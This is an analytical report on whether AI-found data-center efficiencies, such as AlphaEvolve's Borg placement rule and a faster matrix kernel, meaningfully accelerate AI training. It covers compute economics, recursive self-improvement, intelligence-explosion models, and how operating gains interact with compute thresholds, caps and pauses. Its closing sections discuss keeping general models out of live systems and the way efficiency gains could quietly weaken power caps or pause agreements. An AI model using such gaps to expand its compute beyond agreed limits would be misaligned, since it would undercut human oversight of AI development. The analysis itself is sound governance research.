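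Extra CPU capacity speeds up training only to the extent that accelerators are idle while they wait for CPU work. Suppose each round of training takes 100 seconds, and for 20 of them the accelerators are idle while tests run on CPUs. If the job gets 0.7% more CPU capacity, the wait falls from 20 seconds to about 19.9, and the round becomes 0.14% shorter. If the software already keeps the accelerators busy with other attempts during the tests, the round doesn't get shorter.

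The gain could be larger if Google gave all the recovered machines to reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning used 7% of the company's CPU capacity, adding the recovered 0.7% of the fleet would give it a tenth more capacity, cutting the wait to about 18.2 seconds and shortening the round by 1.8%. Google hasn't published the figures needed to replace these assumptions.

Lohmeyer's statement is good evidence that CPU savings can matter to training, but not that a CPU shortage is slowing Google's training now. He gave no figures, and he went on to promote a CPU platform that Google rents to customers. His remark was also about agents in general, and many agents serve customers rather than train models. Those agents compete with reinforcement learning for the same processors.

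### How AI companies divide their compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had for research, training and serving users. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 GPU. The ranges in parentheses are 90% confidence intervals.

| Developer | Compute in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents | Published information about its use |
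|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | About half for research and development (R&D) and half for serving users in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | No published division |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Mostly R&D in the first half of 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | No published division |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | No published division; SpaceX rents some capacity to others |

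Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows a compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the filing attributes less than a third of this expense to serving customers.

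R&D compute includes much more than the training of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that the final training runs for released models accounted for 9.6% of it. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Final runs accounted for 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock market filings.

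None of the three companies published the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu calculated it from estimates of the number of operations each model took to train:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

For the Chinese companies, GPUs were mostly assumed to run at 15–35% of peak speed during the main part of training and to cost $1.50–3.00 an hour. The shares are therefore uncertain, but all three suggest that most R&D compute goes to something other than final training runs.

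A company that gets more compute doesn't necessarily use more in its next final training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Whether the 0.7% of compute that AlphaEvolve recovered reaches AI training depends mostly on how Google divides its compute internally, and outsiders know little about that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 4 million were in operation. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes both outside customers' work and business use of Gemini. DeepMind shares the other half with internal systems such as those that recommend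 content.

DeepMind's estimated 1.58 million H100-equivalents would be about 40% of the 4 million in operation, though the confidence interval runs from a quarter to nearly two-thirds. Most of any accelerators Google recovered could therefore go to other work. Meta similarly divides its computing power between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Outside estimates put the split at roughly half and half in mid-2025, before Meta gave frontier AI a higher priority.

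### Gains measured in days of growth

AI companies' compute is growing so fast that a small one-time gain soon looks minor. If compute multiplies by G every year, it multiplies by G^(t/365) in t days. Setting this equal to 1 + g, where g is the one-time gain, gives the number of days of ordinary growth that would have the same effect:

days = 365 × ln(1 + g) ÷ ln(G)

According to the latest measurement, which Epoch AI reported in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has multiplied by five each year since 2020. At that rate, a 0.7% gain in compute equals 1.6 days of growth.

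| One-time gain | Days at G = 2 | Days at G = 4 | Days at G = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7%, from AlphaEvolve's placement rule | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1.3%, from cutting PUE overhead by 15% at Google's average | 6.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 2.2%, from raising goodput from 90% to 92% | 11.5 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 14%, from Google's increase in goodput from 85% to 97% | 69.0 | 34.5 | 29.7 |

In the table, each gain is assumed to increase training compute by the full percentage. Only the 14% gain equals a month of growth, and it came mainly from ordinary engineering.

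The fivefold annual growth rate is an average since 2020, and Epoch AI has had little data on closed frontier models since early 2025. Other measures are growing at similar or slower rates. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At any of these rates, a 0.7% gain equals less than three days of growth.

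A stronger objection to these small numbers is that a company could concentrate the recovered capacity on training. If a company spends half its compute on R&D and a tenth of that on final training runs, those runs take 5% of the total. These are roughly OpenAI's proportions, though the two figures come from different years. If such a company recovers 0.7% of its compute and divides it in the same proportions as the rest, final runs gain 0.7%, or 1.6 days. If all of it goes to final runs, they gain 14%, or about 30 days, and if it all goes to customers, they gain nothing.

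The 30-day case requires recovered capacity that can run a training job. AlphaEvolve's rule recovers CPU and memory, so Google couldn't directly add the 0.7% to a Gemini run. But if a company recovers accelerator capacity, how it uses that capacity could matter more than how much it recovers.

### A small share of a very large fleet

The opposing view is that 0.7% of Google's fleet is a lot of computing, however fast the fleet grows. Its value can be estimated roughly from Alphabet's accounts. The company spent about $132 billion on property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, and Rijo calculates that it needs to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan, for a total of about $195–205 billion. If Google would otherwise have to buy 0.7% more of everything, the rule would save it about $1.4 billion in 2026.

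This estimate is probably far too high, because the total includes buildings and accelerators, and the rule may not reduce Google's need for either. If a fifth of the spending goes to machines whose CPU and memory the rule manages, the saving falls to about $280 million. That share is an assumption, since the accounts don't show it. Both estimates also assume that the 0.7% figure, from 2025 or earlier, still holds.

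Depreciation gives a more conservative estimate because it spreads the cost of equipment over the years it is used. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, or about $33.5 billion at an annual rate, and 0.7% of that is $234 million. The depreciation figure again includes property that the rule doesn't affect. For comparison, Denain and Wu report that Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in a year.

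The recovered capacity at Meta's site corresponds to about 34 megawatts. The rule doesn't free that power, but that much would support almost 19,000 GB200 accelerators and the equipment around them.

If the rule did recover 0.7% of Google's accelerators, which nobody has shown, that would be about 35,000 H100-equivalents. This is about a third of the roughly 103,000 that OpenAI had in total at the end of 2023, though Google's fleet now grows by that much in a few days.

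The rule can be an excellent investment for Google and still have almost no effect on the pace of AI. Saving even $100 million a year easily justifies the engineers' time, and the dollar value of the saving rises as Google's fleet grows. But recovering the same percentage of a larger fleet doesn't equal more days of growth.

### A direct saving from faster kernels

AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini's training time is easier to trace. It came from a faster kernel for multiplying matrices. The matrices are too large for the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel splits them into blocks. Each block has to fit in that memory, but using small blocks can waste time on moving data. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices.

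Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a better rule for choosing the blocks. The resulting 23% speedup and 1% cut in training time together imply how much of the training time the kernel took. If "23% faster" means that it did 23% more work per second, its running time fell by 18.7% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.23), so:

kernel's original share of training time = 1% ÷ 18.7% = about 5.3%

Even a kernel that took no time would have saved only about 5%. Larger savings would require speeding up many other calculations or changing the training method.

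When each run takes 1% less time, the same accelerators can do about 1% more training, which equals 2.3 days of growth at the latest rate. That is only slightly more than the 1.6 days from the placement rule. But the time is saved within the training run itself, so Google benefits without having to move machines, install chips or change a budget.

The kernel may be worth less money than the placement rule. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024. A 1% saving on that amount would be $5 million, compared with hundreds of millions a year for the placement rule under the assumptions above. Google hasn't published what it spends on training Gemini, and the saving would be larger if the kernel also speeds up experiments.

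### Whether cheaper capacity raises demand

Making a resource cheaper to use can increase total spending on it, because people find more uses for it. Economists call this the *Jevons paradox*. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) applies the term to AI because compute is getting cheaper but use is growing faster, so total spending keeps rising. Axios expected the largest cloud companies to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which would still not meet demand.

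Google's figures fit this description. Shah reports that Google's data centers were processing seven times as many tokens in July 2026 as a year earlier. Lohmeyer said the company's latest platforms do the same work for almost half the cost. Even if that saving applied to every token, Google's total cost of processing them would still have risen about 3.5-fold (7 ÷ 2).

The price *elasticity* of demand is the percentage by which demand rises for each 1% fall in price. When it is above 1, total spending rises as the price falls. If lower cost alone explained Google's growth, the elasticity would be about 2.8, the value at which halving the cost multiplies demand by roughly 7 (2^2.8 ≈ 7). A 0.7% fall in cost would then raise demand by about 2%.

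But lower cost surely explains only part of the growth. Models improved over the same year, and many customers began using agents, which Lohmeyer said make 50–100 times as many requests as other uses. In May, Epoch AI reported that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% in 2026, yet companies were still rushing to rent more. This suggests demand was growing for reasons other than cheaper hardware.

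However, computing work can get cheaper even as the price of a GPU-hour rises. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 77% more of this work. If a GPU-hour costs 30% more but does 77% more work, the work becomes about 27% cheaper. The price and work figures cover different periods and kinds of chips, so this calculation is rough and leaves both explanations possible.

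The exact price elasticity of demand for compute hardly matters for a small operational gain. When customers are already waiting for compute, a company can use recovered capacity immediately without lowering its prices, so the gain is unlikely to reduce data centers' total electricity use.

Strong customer demand also makes it less certain that training will get the recovered capacity. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, more than $5 for every dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. Additional compute might earn less than this average, but the company still has a strong reason to serve customers first when compute is short.

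OpenAI's spending shows that compute for R&D and compute for serving users can grow at the same time. In 2024, it spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, $1.8 billion on serving users, so R&D took nearly three-quarters of the total. By 2025, R&D's share had fallen to about half, although spending on it had risen by around 80%. Most of the additional spending went to serving users, but a large part still went to R&D.

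## Whether these gains can compound, and what they do to limits on compute

If some of the recovered capacity reaches AI research, the gains could in principle compound. Better AI would run data centers better, the data centers would deliver more computing power, and researchers would use it to build better AI. In that case, the growth comparisons above would understate the effect of each gain, because they treat it as a one-time event.

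### The loop and its ceiling

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities of its links. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% better AI gets 0.1% more work out of a data-center fleet, and that 1% more compute makes the next AI 0.5% better. A 1% improvement then leads to a further 0.05% after one trip around the loop and another 0.0025% after the next. The total stays below 1.06% however many trips follow. Growth can continue without outside help only if each trip produces an improvement at least as large as the one before it.

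The first link also weakens over time, because better operation can only remove losses that exist. Consider an imaginary operator with a packing density of 85%, a PUE of 1.09 and goodput of 93%. These are close to figures that Microsoft and Google have published for different systems. If AI removed all three losses, output would rise by a factor of:

(100 ÷ 85) × (1.09 ÷ 1.00) × (100 ÷ 93) = 1.38

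The operator can gain this 38% only once. The table shows what would happen if each generation of AI halved the remaining losses.

| Generation | Packing | PUE | Goodput | Output | Gain over previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 85% | 1.09 | 93% | 1.00 | – |
| First | 92.5% | 1.045 | 96.5% | 1.18 | 17.8% |
| Second | 96.3% | 1.023 | 98.3% | 1.28 | 8.3% |
| Third | 98.1% | 1.011 | 99.1% | 1.33 | 4.0% |
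| Limit | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.38 | – |

Each gain is about half the one before, even though every generation is equally good at finding waste. Real operators would stop well short of the limit because they need spare machines for failures and growth, and cooling always takes some energy. The packing figure comes from ordinary virtual machines, so not all of that capacity could train models.

At the recent fivefold annual growth in training compute, the full 38% gain equals 73 days of growth. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. That figure is the product of annual growth from better hardware (1.5 times), larger investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times), rounded down. At that rate, the 38% gain equals 51 days of growth.

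Cunningham and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. If a kernel runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, so progress there produces a temporary "growth spurt". Some other parts of AI development have had far more room to improve. By their account, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

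### Losses outside the calculation

The strongest objection to the ceiling of 1.38 is that it leaves out capacity that jobs reserve but don't use, which may be a larger loss than the other three combined. The 100-megawatt site in the first section used only half of its allocated capacity. If the operator here had the same problem and AI solved it completely, the ceiling would double to 2.76, equal to about 230 days of growth.

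The ceiling rises again if running GPUs below their maximum speed counts as a loss. Reflection's GPUs reached 21% of their theoretical maximum speed in steady operation. Doubling that would bring the total possible gain to a factor of 5.5, more than a year of growth. A loop with that much room for improvement could matter, although each of these terms is a share that can't exceed 100%.

It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier AI companies. The worst published figures for idle reservations come from shared clusters, interactive work and rarely used models, while a large training run keeps its accelerators busy most of the time. Experiments probably fall in between.

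It is harder to put an upper limit on the gains from fixing wasteful code. An operator can measure how far a machine is from full use, but nobody knows the least computing that a large program needs to do its job. Some programs, but not all, can be rewritten to do the same work with a tenth of the operations. Removing this kind of waste is partly a matter of writing better software, where the limits are much less certain than in running a fleet.

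Losses can also grow with fleet size, because larger training runs stop more often. Better tools might therefore be necessary just to keep goodput at its current level. That would be valuable to a company with a growing fleet, but it would sustain the current pace of progress rather than accelerate it.

### Whether research can speed up without more hardware

The loop is part of a wider debate about AI that improves AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, distinguishes loops in which AI improves software, designs better chips or helps produce more of them. Better fleet operation doesn't fit neatly into any of these, because it is a software improvement that yields more physical computing. Most of the debate concerns the first loop, which could lead to a *software intelligence explosion*, an acceleration in AI progress that sustains itself with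 no additional hardware.

The main objection is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this objection with a standard economic formula before arguing against it:

speed of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Labor here means the thinking that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. Today's values of compute, labor and speed are all 1. The number ρ (rho) describes how well labor can replace compute. If ρ is negative, the labor term shrinks toward zero as labor grows, which leaves:

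maximum speed = compute × 2^(−1/ρ)

Epoch AI used a ρ of about −0.4, taken from a study of American manufacturing. At that value, even unlimited AI researchers would make progress only about 6 times as fast as today. Forethought thinks ρ is more likely to lie between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2 the maximum is 32 times today's pace, and at 0 there is no maximum.

Several of Forethought's reasons concern how research differs from factory work. Manufacturing studies measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. And researchers need only one low-compute way to improve AI, such as using small experiments to predict the results of large ones. Forethought nevertheless gives only a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as at least a 100,000-fold rise in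 effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

This exchange barely mentions data-center operations. Forethought's imagined skeptic concedes that a company can "optimise the use of that compute a bit", and Forethought lists "optimising every part of the stack" among the things abundant AI labor could do. Neither side estimates the size of the gain.

Under the formula, if all the recovered capacity went to research, better operation would raise compute from 1 to 1.38 and the maximum speed by the same factor. The maximum speed would go from 5.7 to 7.8 with ρ at −0.4, and from 32 to 44 with ρ at −0.2. This gain matters most if the skeptics are right about bottlenecks, though even then there would still be a limit on speed. If labor can easily replace compute, a little more compute makes less difference.

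### Evidence about the bottleneck

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well labor and compute replace each other, using estimates of staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 if the two inputs are substitutes and below 1 if each needs the other.

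Whitfill and Wu's result depended entirely on how they defined the second input. When they used the amount of research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so labor could readily replace compute. When they used the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The data can't show which definition is right. They had only 27 observations and had to assume the same ratio of research compute to training compute for every company and year. They mention AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in training time as an example of AI improving AI, but not its rule for Borg.

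Forethought responds to the second definition by arguing that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for a decade. The number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has therefore fallen, yet algorithms have kept improving. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives a reason to doubt that small experiments are enough. In that research, the algorithmic improvements that most increased capabilities at large scale also took the most compute to find and validate.

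Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that existing data can't settle whether software gains would compound into an intelligence explosion. That depends on the return to research, which is 2 if doubling research effort quadruples software efficiency. An explosion needs a return above 1. Most of their central estimates are above 1, but allowing for fixed compute cuts them all by two-thirds, to below 1. They suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing each group's progress. Such an experiment would also help to value gains from data-center operations, because it would show how much research an extra 1% of compute makes possible.

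Two papers from 2026 are less pessimistic, though neither confidently predicts an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude over a period in which the company's models rose 16 points on the index. That is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and the reported gain is probably too high. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is increasing, so they don't rule out an explosion in the near future.

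In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that an intelligence explosion requires two things to improve fast enough: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the research output that AI gets from each unit of compute. The rate of return for each must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. Because the second return is so close to 1, even a small lasting change in it could determine whether an explosion occurs.

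Better operation doesn't provide a lasting change. Tadepalli's condition doesn't include the amount of hardware, so 38% more of it would speed up research without affecting whether the acceleration continues. Better packing could be counted as higher output per unit of compute, but that would help only until there was no wasted capacity left to recover, and the condition concerns progress that continues indefinitely.

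Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an operational problem, which is unusual in this debate. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, a job that normally takes two to three days. Anthropic presents this as evidence of engineering skill and doesn't estimate the computing time saved. It also expects that if AI systems could build their own successors, the pace of progress would depend entirely on available compute and on how fast those systems found more efficient algorithms. Compute saved by running data centers better would then be worth more to AI developers than it is now.

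The debate also includes a financial feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening at individual companies. Unlike removing waste, which can't raise efficiency above 100%, this loop has no such ceiling, although power, capital or the size of the economy could eventually limit it.

### What confining an AI to a narrow task achieves

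None of the systems that produce operating gains needs to do AI research. A cooling controller needs no model of people or of itself, and it works within safety limits. These restrictions reduce the harm the controller can do directly, but they don't limit how the company uses the saved power, which can run a hospital's database or train a frontier model.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, offers a way to think about such systems, describing advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task, rather than the single self-rewriting agent many people had imagined. Some of these services "directly or indirectly" help develop new ones, so together they could improve AI technology recursively even if no single system improved itself. Drexler also expected that automating fairly narrow kinds of search could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas. In a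 later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler writes that this picture fits current AI quite well, although language models turned out very different from anything the original report anticipated.

Data-center operation fits the indirect part of this description, but indirect help can be weak. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) points out that AI systems that make training or inference more efficient don't make the research process itself more efficient. For example, AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg may free up computing power for Google to run more searches, but it doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at searching. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns that improving one component doesn't necessarily improve a system's general ability to do research.

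The Borg rule also shows that an AI can be much more general than the solution it finds. Google's search used large language models that can write many kinds of programs, but the few lines of code that Google installed can only rank machines. Drexler recommends separating development from use in this way, partly because a stable product is easier to test before anyone relies on it.

Separation works less well as the output grows. Google's engineers reviewed more than 6,400 changes from ECO, and no one could study that much code as closely as a single formula. There is no separation when a general model runs the equipment itself. A closed list of actions, like the one for Microsoft's repair agents, limits each step, but a language model still makes decisions during operation. An operator that wants the safety benefits of narrow systems therefore has to keep the general model out of the live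 system or strictly limit its permissions. Neither precaution slows AI development if the recovered capacity is used for that development.

### Thresholds and caps

Operating gains can weaken some legal limits on compute but not others. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and its developer then has extra duties. This count depends on the model and the training method, so a run that needs 2 × 10^25 operations exceeds the threshold however efficiently the data center operates.

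A well-run fleet reaches the threshold sooner. The imaginary site in the first section delivers 27 quintillion operations per second, so it would perform 10^25 operations in 4.3 days. With 1.38 times the output, it would take 3.1 days. Better fault recovery could also matter slightly if repeated steps count toward the threshold, because fewer of the allowed operations would go to repeating lost work.

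Better algorithms are a much bigger problem for this kind of threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model trained with just under 10^25 operations would be as capable as one trained with three times as many a year earlier.

A cap on chips, power or spending limits what a company has rather than what it does in one training run. The table applies the earlier illustration to each kind of limit, assuming that all recovered capacity goes to training and that a company with spare power can install more chips.

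| What the rule limits | Savings that allow more training under it | Possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per training run | None | None |
| Number of accelerators | Packing and goodput | 27% |
| Power | Packing, PUE and goodput | 38% |
| Spending | Packing, goodput and part of the PUE saving | 27–38% |

A lower PUE doesn't help a company under a cap on accelerators, because the company can't use the freed power to run more of them. It helps only partly under a spending cap, because electricity and cooling equipment are just part of the cost of computing.

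A government could offset the full 38% by setting its power cap about 27% lower (1 − 1 ÷ 1.38). It would need a larger margin if companies also had many idle reservations to eliminate, and a cap would give them a stronger reason to eliminate these because they could no longer buy more machines instead. But the margin for operating losses has an upper limit. Inspectors could estimate that limit from a company's utilization records, though they have no similar record for estimating how much its algorithms could improve.

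The same issue would arise in a pause. Anthropic supports having the option of a verifiable slowdown or temporary pause in frontier AI development, and says it would expect to take part if other leading developers did. It notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that an agreement would have to specify what starts and ends the pause, but it doesn't address whether companies could keep improving their data centers during a pause. If they could, each could train more on the same chips when the pause ended, without breaking the agreement.
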